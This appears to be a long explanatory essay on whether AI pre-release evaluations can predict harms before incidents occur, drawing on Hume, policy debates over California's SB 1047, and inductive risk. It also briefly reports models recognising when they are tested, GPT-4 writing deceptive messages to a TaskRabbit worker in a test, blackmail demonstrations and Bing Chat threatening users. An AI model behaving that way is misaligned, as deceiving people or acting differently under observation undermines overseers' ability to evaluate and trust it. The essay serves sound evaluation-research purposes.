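# Whether Evaluations Can Tell Us What Harm an AI System Will Do Before It Has Done Any

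## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build AI systems test them before release. Testers give a system questions and tasks, score its responses and record their conclusions about its dangers. The company then decides whether to release the system and with what safeguards. A few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of this process a legal duty, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped write. Researchers disagree about how much such testing can establish. They disagree most about systems that have not yet harmed anyone, because there is no record of harm to check the tests against.

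In this example, whose details and figures are invented, a company has built a new assistant that answers questions about health. Its testers have asked the assistant thousands of questions, but the public has not used it, and it has hurt no one. At the meeting to decide on its release, someone asks what harm it will do. They are thinking of a case where a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, the assistant names ten times the right dose, and the parent gives it.

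### Three claims that a test might support

The testers might reply that the assistant can name such a dose, that it will do so at a certain rate (say, eleven times in every 100,000 conversations), or that it will not do so. Each reply needs its own evidence, but the word "safe" tends to obscure the differences between them.

One recorded overdose answer is enough to show that a system can give one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call such a result a lower bound in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, because once a system has done a task, testers know that it can do at least that much.

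To estimate a failure rate, the testers need a count of failures, a count of occasions on which the assistant could have failed, and some reason to think those occasions resemble the ones it will meet in use. The last is the hard part. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a system answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, one can predict a similar score on further questions from the same set, but the tasks it meets in use do not come from that set.

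"It will not" covers every conversation that any user will ever have, including kinds that no tester thought of. The obvious evidence is a clean test, meaning one in which the failure looked for did not appear, but the failure may be too rare to have turned up, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes current tests as generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The company could also support the claim with, for instance, a filter that deletes every answer containing a dose. The claim would then depend on how well the filter works, and much less on the clean answers.

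### Terms

Harm here means damage to people, property, institutions or rights that an AI system causes or helps to cause. "Helps to cause" covers cases where a person acts on the system's output, such as a parent who gives a child the wrong dose of medicine because the system recommended it. Until the dose hurts someone, the recommendation is closer to what Bengio and colleagues call a hazard, an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. They use "risk" for the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

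An incident is an event outside a test in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses, and they note that no agreed definition existed as of July 2025. Their examples include a $25.6 million fraud and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code. They also list demonstrations that models are capable of blackmail. Under the definition used here, those are findings about capability, unless a model actually blackmailed someone. If a system under test breaks into a stranger's computers, that is an incident, because the damage occurred outside the test.

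Capability is what a system can do when it is well prompted and equipped. The equipment can make a large difference. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows in one benchmark. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter, philosophical account, on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This account fits a little awkwardly with the idea that one success is enough to show a capability. One overdose answer shows that the assistant can produce such an answer, but not whether it could do so on demand. Reliability may matter a good deal to someone worried about weapons design, but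 an assistant needs to give a fatal dose only once to do harm.

Propensity is what a system tends to do when nobody steers it towards that behaviour. Two assistants might know the right doses equally well, but one of them might guess when it is unsure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers some evidence that distinguishing propensity from capability is useful. The study developed tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, and found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently in ways their propensities predicted. Predictions based on both capabilities and propensities were more accurate than those based on capabilities alone. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 document, states that judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause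 harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it.

Prevalence is how often a behaviour occurs in real use, for example per 100,000 replies. It depends on the users as well as the system, so a behaviour's prevalence can differ between pharmacists and worried parents even when they use the same assistant with the same propensities.

Deployment is the use of a system for real work, by the public or inside the company that built it. The definition includes internal use, which many people leave out, because a system can do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a powerful system with aims of its own could cause a catastrophe during internal use.

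External validity is the degree to which a test result holds under other conditions, while internal validity is its accuracy within the test itself. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that whether a problem affects internal or external validity depends on what the test is claimed to measure. Suppose a test cuts an AI agent off after a fixed amount of text. If the testers want to know what the model can do, the cut-off makes the result inaccurate. If they want to know what it can do within that limit, the result is accurate but may not apply to people who use the model without the limit.

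### From a test result to a claim about the world

The company's testers have scores, but the person at the meeting asked about children. Using the scores to answer that question takes several steps. The first is choosing which harm to test for, and the testers chose overdoses. They may have overlooked that the assistant talks people out of seeing a doctor. If so, careful work in the later steps won't make up for the omission.

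Next they need a measurable stand-in, since they cannot let children take the medicine and count the injuries. They count wrong doses on the screen instead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the same problem with bioweapons. Nobody can run the experiment in which an amateur tries to build one with AI help, but testers can check whether a model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. A stand-in has what measurement theorists call construct validity if it captures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence for construct validity. The kind that bears most directly on harm is predictive evidence, which shows whether the score predicts performance in deployment.

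Many tests are weak at this step. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition. Bengio and colleagues describe a case similar to the invented one. Researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so anyone using those scores as the stand-in would have missed the difference.

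The testers then sample situations. Suppose they expect trouble with muddled units, such as teaspoons and millilitres in one question, and write half their test questions that way. Suppose also that the assistant gets one in 100 of the muddled questions dangerously wrong, and one in 100,000 of the ordinary ones. Its failure rate in the test is about 500 per 100,000. If only one real question in 100 is muddled, its rate in use is

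(0.01 × 0.01) + (0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.00011,

or about 11 per 100,000. The assistant is the same in both cases, and the rates differ by a factor of about 45. A test made mostly of easy questions would err in the other direction. One remedy is deployment simulation, in which testers replay earlier users' conversations with the unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave. Cruder habits are common: *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, that is, on whatever cases were easy to get. It asks researchers to state which population a score is meant to describe, and which decision it should inform, before they read anything into a difference between scores.

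A person or another AI model must also score the outputs. If the scorer overlooks one overdose in five, the true count is a quarter higher than the recorded one. Scoring also involves interpretation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets out a rubric for grading studies, which includes whether the researchers ruled out more ordinary explanations, such as that the model had memorised its response or was just following an instruction.

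The next step is extrapolation from the test to use, where external validity matters most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) says that the significance of a dangerous-capability test depends on whether the tested abilities transfer to the environments, tools and permissions in which the harm would happen. Several moderate abilities may also allow effective action when combined in a suitable workflow, so testing each separately can understate the danger. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from use.

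Last, the testers have to account for what people will do with the outputs. At a million conversations a day, 11 wrong doses per 100,000 come to 110 a day. If one parent in fifty gives the dose without reading the label, about two children a day receive it. If one in five hundred does, it is about one child every four or five days. The company's test provides no evidence about which rate is closer to the truth. *Reality Check* (2025) says that arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarking is that it leaves out how people interpret and act on an AI system's outputs.

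### Three standards of knowledge

People at the meeting could see every step and still disagree about whether the company knows what the assistant will do, because they could have very different standards for what counts as knowing.

Certainty is the most demanding standard, since it requires evidence that leaves no room for error. A justified probability is less demanding. It is a figure or a range, supported by reasons, that could still turn out wrong in a given case. Enough confidence to act is a practical standard that depends on the stakes. In the simplest case, a precaution costs C and would fully prevent a loss L that has probability p. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, a probability just above one in a thousand is enough, and it may be enough to know that p exceeds that threshold.

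AI companies already act without certainty. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues recount, tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models would do so. Signatories of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, recognise the precautionary principle for risks that no one can yet assess completely with the available data. Policymakers must also choose between acting before the evidence is strong and waiting while harm may occur, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

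Much of the dispute over testing comes from mixing these standards. A critic says that nobody can know before release that the assistant is harmless, and by "know" he means be certain. He may cite the problem of induction, Hume's question of what justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. A tester replies that she does know how the assistant will behave, meaning that she can estimate a rate of about 11 per 100,000. A regulator says that he knows enough to require a warning on every answer about doses. These three claims are compatible because each applies a different standard of knowledge.

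### Experience of a system and experience of harm

"Experience" is ambiguous in a similar way. A tester who reads a tenfold dose on her screen has experience of the system but not of any harm it causes, because nobody has taken the medicine. Wei and Heim divide an incident into stages that help separate the two, although they designed the stages for reporting systems. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as a tendency to misread units. When the hazard meets an outside environment, it creates a situation in which an incident is possible. The result is a near miss if a pharmacist catches the error, or a harm event if nobody does. Testers can find the hazard and imitate the situation, but they can't observe the harm event unless a test goes badly wrong.

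People also have experience of the same harm from other causes. Doctors know from cases that did not involve AI what a tenfold dose of many medicines does to a child. A forecast about the assistant can combine that knowledge with what the testers saw, and so draw on experience of both the system and the harm before the assistant has hurt any child. Anyone who holds that knowledge of harm must come from experience therefore has to say whether they mean experience of the system, of that kind of harm, or of harm that this particular system has done.

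### The three views

Some people think we can know an AI system's harms only after incidents have shown them. On this view, we can learn little about harm from a pre-release score until real incidents have shown how well such scores predict it.

Others hold that we can get that knowledge in advance from predictive evaluations, which are tests or models used to predict what a system will do in use. They see the steps from test to claim as sources of error that testers can measure and reduce, as forecasters do in other fields.

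Still others, including Barnett and Thiergart, argue that tests can prove a system is capable of dangerous behavior but can never establish that it is safe, because testers who see no such behavior may have failed to bring it out.

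## The view that knowledge of AI harm comes from experience of harm

No one in the debate over testing denies that experience matters, but people who hold this view think no one can say what damage a new kind of system will do until the world has had some experience with it. An economist and several members of Congress have defended versions of this view, and the underlying argument is nearly three centuries old.

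### Hume on causes

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume separates two kinds of knowledge. Some truths, such as Pythagoras's theorem, follow from the ideas in them, so a person could work them out even in a world without triangles. The opposite of a matter of fact, however, is always conceivable. The claim that the sun won't rise tomorrow is probably false, but it doesn't contradict itself. We rely on cause and effect to infer facts we haven't observed from those we have, and Hume claims that we learn causes only from experience. He imagines Adam on his first day, with perfect powers of reasoning and no memories. Adam couldn't discover by studying a pool of water that it would suffocate him, because the effect is a separate event from the cause and can't be found by examining the cause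 alone.

Hume expected readers to resist the claim that we learn effects only from experience when it was applied to familiar things like billiard balls, because people forget that they ever had to learn how those behave. He thought they would accept it more easily for gunpowder, magnets, and anything that works by "an intricate machinery or secret structure of parts". A large language model fits that description well. Its developers can print out all the billions of numbers that make it up, but they have to run it to find out whether it will give a parent the wrong dose of a medicine.

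In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on that risk, according to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One entrant used Hume to argue that "a sufficiently intelligent AI would cause a catastrophe" is a claim about cause and effect, so it can be known only from experience, not by reasoning alone. Nobody has observed a system far more intelligent than people. Someone convinced by years of thinking about the arguments may therefore have become much more confident without gaining much evidence.

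This seems right, but it doesn't show that the experience has to come from incidents. Hume counts experiments as experience, along with experience of similar things. Adam could find out about water without drowning, by holding his face under for a few seconds. A test of an AI system is experience of about that kind. The entrant accepts this, treating observation of existing systems as evidence and praising Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for experimenting on the systems it has because theory alone is a poor guide to such a large space of possible systems. The entrant is arguing against armchair reasoning, and that argument would be hard to use against a tester who has just watched the assistant recommend ten times the right dose.

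What the tester does have to defend is the similarity between her test and the cases she wants to predict. Hume remarks that eggs look as alike as anything can, and yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. (The problem of induction, which he raises in the same work, is a different and harder matter.)

### The argument from history

The entrant's second argument is about societies. The entrant reads Hume's history of England as showing repeatedly that events which seem to be the work of a few individuals depended on circumstances that no one understood at the time. No blacksmith in 1450 could have predicted the semiconductor. If AI changes a whole society, a forecaster would have to predict how that society will develop as well as what the AI will do.

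The economist Tyler Cowen drew a stronger conclusion from the same kind of history in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He says nobody at the start of printing, or of fossil fuels, had much idea what was coming, and nobody now can predict even the medium-term results of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means regarding every specific scenario as unlikely, including human extinction. He also argues that destruction is easier to describe than the way a complicated society holds together, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate will grow gloomier the longer they talk, whatever the truth is. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and replies that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the period of slow technological change is ending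 anyway, and that we "should take the plunge".

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies to Cowen and accuses him of moving from "we have no idea" to "it will be fine". That is a little unfair, since Cowen argues mainly that the alternatives to going ahead are worse. But Cowen also calls extinction a distant possibility, and it isn't clear that someone who says we have no idea what will happen can claim that. Many different scenarios could lead to extinction. If there were fifty mutually exclusive ones, each with a one in 500 chance, the total chance would be 10%.

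A commenter on the Hume essay made a related point about wide uncertainty. Suppose I think there is a 10% chance that I'll later believe, for good reasons, that the risk of catastrophe is at least 5%. Then my estimate today should be at least 0.5% (0.1 × 0.05). So people who expect to learn a lot from experience can't be very confident now that what they learn will be reassuring.

Another reply, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, points out that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will affect the next hundred years. I think this is the better objection, and Cowen partly concedes it when he says that people can predict the short term, "albeit imperfectly". Whether an assistant will misstate doses next month is a short-term question, unlike the kind he has in mind, such as how cheap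 medical advice will affect the medical profession by 2045.

Cowen's argument that long-run social effects are unpredictable also weakens the case for waiting for incidents. If he is right, early incidents won't reveal those effects much better than tests do. A reader of the first printed pamphlets had plenty of experience with printing but would still not have foreseen the Wars of Religion.

### The missing reference class

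Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower, more statistical case. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider the ways a forecaster might justify to a sceptic a figure such as a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

Most forecasters count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this is harder for some events than others. It is easy for coin tosses, while estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still treat the event as another failed negotiation or withdrawal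 from an international agreement. They argue that extinction caused by AI is much less like any past event. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but we can't learn from either whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Scientists have records of thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become less frequent as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one will occur without having observed any. Nothing similar exists for technological progress and government.

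That leaves expert judgement, and the experts disagree widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, was 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

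Forecasters' track records cannot settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are perfect except that one never gives a probability below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. They calculate that, under one standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the other to be 95% sure of outscoring her. The number is so large mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, it would take roughly a hundred thousand forecasts, which is still more than anyone makes.

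Zachary Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to supply the missing reference classes. Depending on how he combined them, the starting probability that AI as capable as people would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six. He takes this as a non-speculative case for concern, but a sceptic could equally point out that the top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom.

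I think Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that nobody should quote 3% or 10% as though it were an insurer's figure. But they haven't shown that a harm must happen before we can know about it. Their own asteroid example suggests otherwise, since they are willing to estimate the frequency of an impact no one has lived through. Their argument also weakens quickly as the harm becomes more ordinary. Pharmacists have long misread prescriptions, and earlier chatbots have given bad medical advice, so anyone forecasting wrong doses from a new assistant has several reference classes to choose from.

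### The California bill and the case for gradual release

The view had its most visible political success in 2024, over SB 1047, a California bill meant to keep AI from contributing to bioweapons and other catastrophes. On 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to the state senator behind the bill (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. She wrote that discrimination and misinformation were "already a problem in our communities", and that the bill largely ignored them. She also argued that the science of testing was not developed enough for the bill to rely on. Developers would face liability based on guidance that nobody had yet written, and they had no standardised evaluation with which to determine confidently that a system could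 cause a "critical harm". She expected the bill itself to do harm, because developers liable for other people's misuse would stop releasing their models openly.

House Science Committee Democrats list Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California as the writers of a 15 August letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. He vetoed the bill on 29 September. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that Google and Mozilla were also among the critics who had urged him to veto it.

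*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects similar statements. Newsom's veto message called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, dismissed rules against AI discrimination because "there really hasn't been massive evidence" of it. But a month or two earlier, Lofgren, who belongs to the same camp, had given discrimination as her example of a harm with ample evidence.

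A critic of early regulation still needs some way to learn about harm, and the usual proposal is gradual release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all publicly committed to staged deployment, according to Casper and colleagues. The invented health assistant shows why this is attractive. At a million conversations a day, with one parent in fifty not reading the label, about two children a day would receive a wrong dose. In a trial of 10,000 conversations a day, the assistant would state about one wrong dose a day, and a child would receive one roughly every 45 days. An attentive company would have a good chance of finding the fault in its logs before then.

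When gradual release goes well, the company learns from wrong answers on a screen, which are the same sort of evidence that tests provide, but better sampled. Gradual release works well for harms that show up early and often and that the company can still reverse. It works badly if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because the company can't recall the copies. It also gives little warning of a harm that arrives all at once. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth.

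### Who actually requires incidents

Judging by what they ask for, very few of these people hold that knowledge of AI harm must come from experience of harm. The Hume essay requires observation of real systems. Cowen doesn't ask for incidents or tests, because he thinks neither would let anyone see far enough ahead, but he still supports work on making AI systems safer. Narayanan and Kapoor want past cases, or a solid theory, behind any probability that a government uses to restrict people's freedom. They don't object to forecasts as an academic activity, and they say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. An experiment could measure Casado's marginal risk, for instance by giving some novices a search engine and others a model and comparing how far each group gets with a dangerous task.

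Helberg comes closest to requiring incidents as evidence. Lofgren's letter suggests a similar view, since the risks she calls "demonstrable" have already hurt people. But her complaint that evaluations are immature would make little sense if she thought no evaluation could ever count as evidence. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she asked for a framework "based on empirical data" when Newsom vetoed the bill, and empirical data can include test results.

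The strict view appears mostly as an unstated premise, when someone argues that no catastrophe is coming because none has happened so far. In a parable from Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a salesman for a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with the money of later ones, says that every investor so far has got back 144% of their money after two years, and that anyone who expects a different result must be relying on elaborate theories about the founder's hidden finances. His figures are accurate, but a Ponzi scheme produces excellent returns until it collapses, so investors can't tell from their returns whether they are in one. Similarly, if past models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, they would have a clean record whether or not stronger models are dangerous.

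### What waiting does to the evidence

The "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting while harm may occur, partly supports the camp's caution. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to AI systems improving quickly while evidence about their effects accumulates slowly. Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary. Lofgren's letter is largely about the mistake of adopting such measures, and her worry about open models is a reasonable example.

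Casper and colleagues argue that setting too high a bar for action can keep evidence from emerging, whereas the dilemma implies that evidence arrives by itself at a fixed speed. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms to be careful about writing down the dangers their engineers notice, because those documents may later be used against the firms in court. A government that won't demand records until it sees proof of harm may therefore wait a long time.

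They add that researchers study what is easy to measure. For example, it is fairly simple to train a model not to insult a group of people openly, but the same model may still associate that group with worse things in ways that are harder to detect. A policymaker who looks only at established results will miss what researchers have not studied.

Their remedy depends on distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They say thin evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen goals, most of which would produce information. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders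 assess them too, monitor what happens after release and report serious incidents. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the European Union required monitoring reports after release.

The same paper spends several pages on the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research as a way to delay regulation. The history is accurate, but it doesn't show that a particular call for evidence is mistaken. The paper's ozone layer example is more convincing. It quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it. The prediction was part of the reason people went to look. If they had insisted on seeing the damage first, they would have had less reason to build the instruments that could find it.

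One of Casper and colleagues' main targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, including Narayanan, which held that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found its recommendations too vague to use. In July 2025 all seventeen, with three new co-authors, published more definite recommendations. They want governments to encourage testing before release, both by developers and by trusted outsiders who disclose who paid them and how much access they had. They also want governments to make large AI companies tell the public more about their safety practices, and to track harms after release, perhaps using a database like the one where American companies report cyberattacks. Researchers who probe a company's model in good faith would get legal protection, since many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that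 reveals how a model could be misused. The group also suggests agreeing in advance on what policy each finding should lead to, so that people who disagree about whether a finding will ever come can still work together on the response.

The two groups' positions are now close. Both treat missing evidence as a reason to gather it, and both count tests before release as a way to do so. They still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it does something expensive.

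### Inductive risk

That disagreement concerns what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he said we would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

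A rough calculation shows how this applies to rules for AI. A precaution that removes the whole of a risk is worth taking when the probability p exceeds C/L, its cost divided by the loss. If it removes only a share r of the risk, the condition becomes

p > C / (r × L).

Suppose a model has probability p of causing a $1 billion loss. Withdrawing the model costs $100 million and removes the whole risk, so it is worth doing if p is above 10%. Requiring test results and incident reports costs $1 million and removes perhaps a tenth of the risk, so it is worth doing if p is above 1%. A regulator who puts p at 3% should therefore require the reports and leave the model on sale. The reports will also help her find out whether 3% was right.

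This is roughly why Casper and colleagues are willing to accept weaker evidence for process rules, but they could be wrong to do so when a rule is expensive and removes little risk. If the paperwork cost $20 million and removed only a tenth of the risk, p would have to exceed 20%, and she would need stronger evidence for the paperwork than for the withdrawal. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is plausible, but they would need to show that the same is true of a full outside assessment of every advanced model.

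Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let whoever has to act weigh the consequences. Testers would then report their estimate of the failure rate, and the people deciding on release would weigh the risk to children. Heather Douglas argued from 2000 onwards that the division can't be so clean, because scientists also make uncertain choices while producing the evidence. A tester scoring the health assistant will come across answers that give two and a half times the right dose of a medicine with a fairly wide safety margin. She has to decide whether to count them as failures before she can report any rate. If she does, the company may hold back a useful product, and if she doesn't, it may release a dangerous one.

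## The view that tests and models can reveal harm before it happens

People who think we can know about harms in advance can accept almost everything Hume says, since he counts experiments as experience. If an AI system recommends an overdose of a child's medicine to a tester, that is as real an observation as if it had given a parent the same answer, and the test puts no child at risk.

### A test as an experiment

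*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and 19 co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, is an early statement of this view. It defines model evaluation as "empirical assessment of a model's properties" and points out that safety rules for food, drugs, cars and airliners already rely on tools for assessing new products.

One advantage of testing over waiting for reports is that a tester can change one factor at a time. Suppose a company suspects that the health assistant makes errors when a question mixes teaspoons with millilitres. It could search its records for such questions, but parents who mix units may also be more tired than others or have younger children, and those differences could explain the errors. A tester can write a thousand questions, change only the units, and see whether the errors appear.

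AI testers also have an advantage over drug testers. A drug trial uses a drug's effects in some people to predict its effects in others, while an AI company can test an exact copy of the model it plans to release. The users, tools and instructions may all be different after release, so testers still have to infer how the model will behave under those conditions.

### What one demonstration proves

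One overdose answer proves that the assistant can give one, and no number of correct answers afterwards will undo the proof. (Failing to find such an answer proves much less.)

Before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023, testers from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The test showed that GPT-4 could write such messages, and no fraud had to happen first for people to learn this. It was weaker evidence that GPT-4 could carry out a whole deception alone, because people set up the task and helped run it.

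A demonstration proves only what the system itself contributed. A model that picks the right answer to a four-option question may have guessed, and one that solves a published puzzle may have remembered the solution. Testers can address both problems by repeating the test with new questions, and they can also record every hint they gave.

Merely showing that something is possible can matter a great deal. Shevlane and colleagues worry that publishing test results could encourage someone to invest in a new weapon, and they recall a saying that in the 1940s the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible. Their worry makes sense only if people can learn something true about a harm from a test before anyone has suffered it.

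### Building a rare harm from parts

A harm can be new even when every step towards it is familiar. Engineers use this fact to estimate how often accidents that have never happened are likely to occur.

Suppose a hospital uses the health assistant to recommend doses. The figures here are invented. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a faulty update makes the assistant recommend ten times the right dose of some medicine. A filter compares the dose with a reference table and misses 1 in 100 of these errors. A pharmacist then checks the dose and misses 1 in 10 of the errors that get past the filter. No patient has received an overdose this way, but the hospital has seen faulty updates and has tested the filter and the pharmacist with deliberate mistakes.

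An event tree starts with a first failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. This one has three endings:

| After the faulty update | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops the dose | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| The filter misses it and the pharmacist stops it | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| Both miss it | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |

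The chance of an overdose is 1 in 100,000 a year. The hospital could not have estimated this by counting overdoses, because it would expect to wait about 100,000 years for the first one.

Multiplying like this is correct only if each figure describes the cases that reach that safeguard. The pharmacist's 1 in 10 must come from errors the filter missed. If the hospital measured it on a random sample of errors, it may be too low, because an error plausible enough to pass the filter may well look reasonable to her.

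A shared cause can do much more damage to the estimate. Suppose the pharmacist looks up doses in the same reference table that the filter uses, and one faulty update in twenty corrupts the table as well. In those cases neither safeguard works. If s is the share of faulty updates that defeat both safeguards, the chance of an overdose is

0.01 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.01 × 0.1].

If s is 0.05, the risk is about 0.00051, or 1 in 2,000 a year, which is about fifty times the first estimate. About 98% of that risk comes from the shared cause. Even if only one faulty update in a thousand corrupted the table, the risk would be double the first estimate. The hospital could measure the filter and the pharmacist perfectly and still badly underestimate the risk because it hadn't checked where the pharmacist gets her numbers.

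### The ozone layer

The best precedent for this kind of reasoning comes from chemistry. In 1972 Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, learned that James Lovelock had detected an artificial gas, CCl₃F, in the air near his home in Ireland. Lovelock had also found it in every air sample from a voyage to Antarctica. CCl₃F is a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, a kind of chemical that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. Rowland (2006) recalls in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* that he and Mario Molina set out to determine what would eventually happen to the gas, though neither had much experience with atmospheric chemistry.

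They went through the usual ways in which gases leave the lower atmosphere and found that none of them applied. Sunlight at low altitudes doesn't break CFCs apart, rain hardly dissolves them, and they don't react with the substances that remove most other gases. The molecules would therefore drift about for decades until some of them reached an altitude of about 30 kilometres. There, harsher ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Chemists could measure in the laboratory what those atoms would do next:

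Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃). The second reaction frees the chlorine to repeat this, perhaps a thousand times, before another reaction interrupts it.

In 1974 Molina and Rowland calculated that if CFC emissions stayed at their 1972 level, the stratosphere would eventually lose 10% or more of its ozone. They had not observed any loss, and based the forecast on the properties of CFCs, the rates of chemical reactions and a simple model of how air rises. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere and found that CCl₃F became scarcer with altitude as Molina and Rowland had calculated. Their estimate that CCl₃F would last 40 to 60 years in the atmosphere was also consistent with the later figure of 45. These checks confirmed where the chlorine would come from, but didn't directly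 test the predicted loss of ozone.

The forecast missed the worst of the damage, which Rowland calls "totally unexpected". In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was disappearing each spring. The October average had fallen from 300–320 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984.

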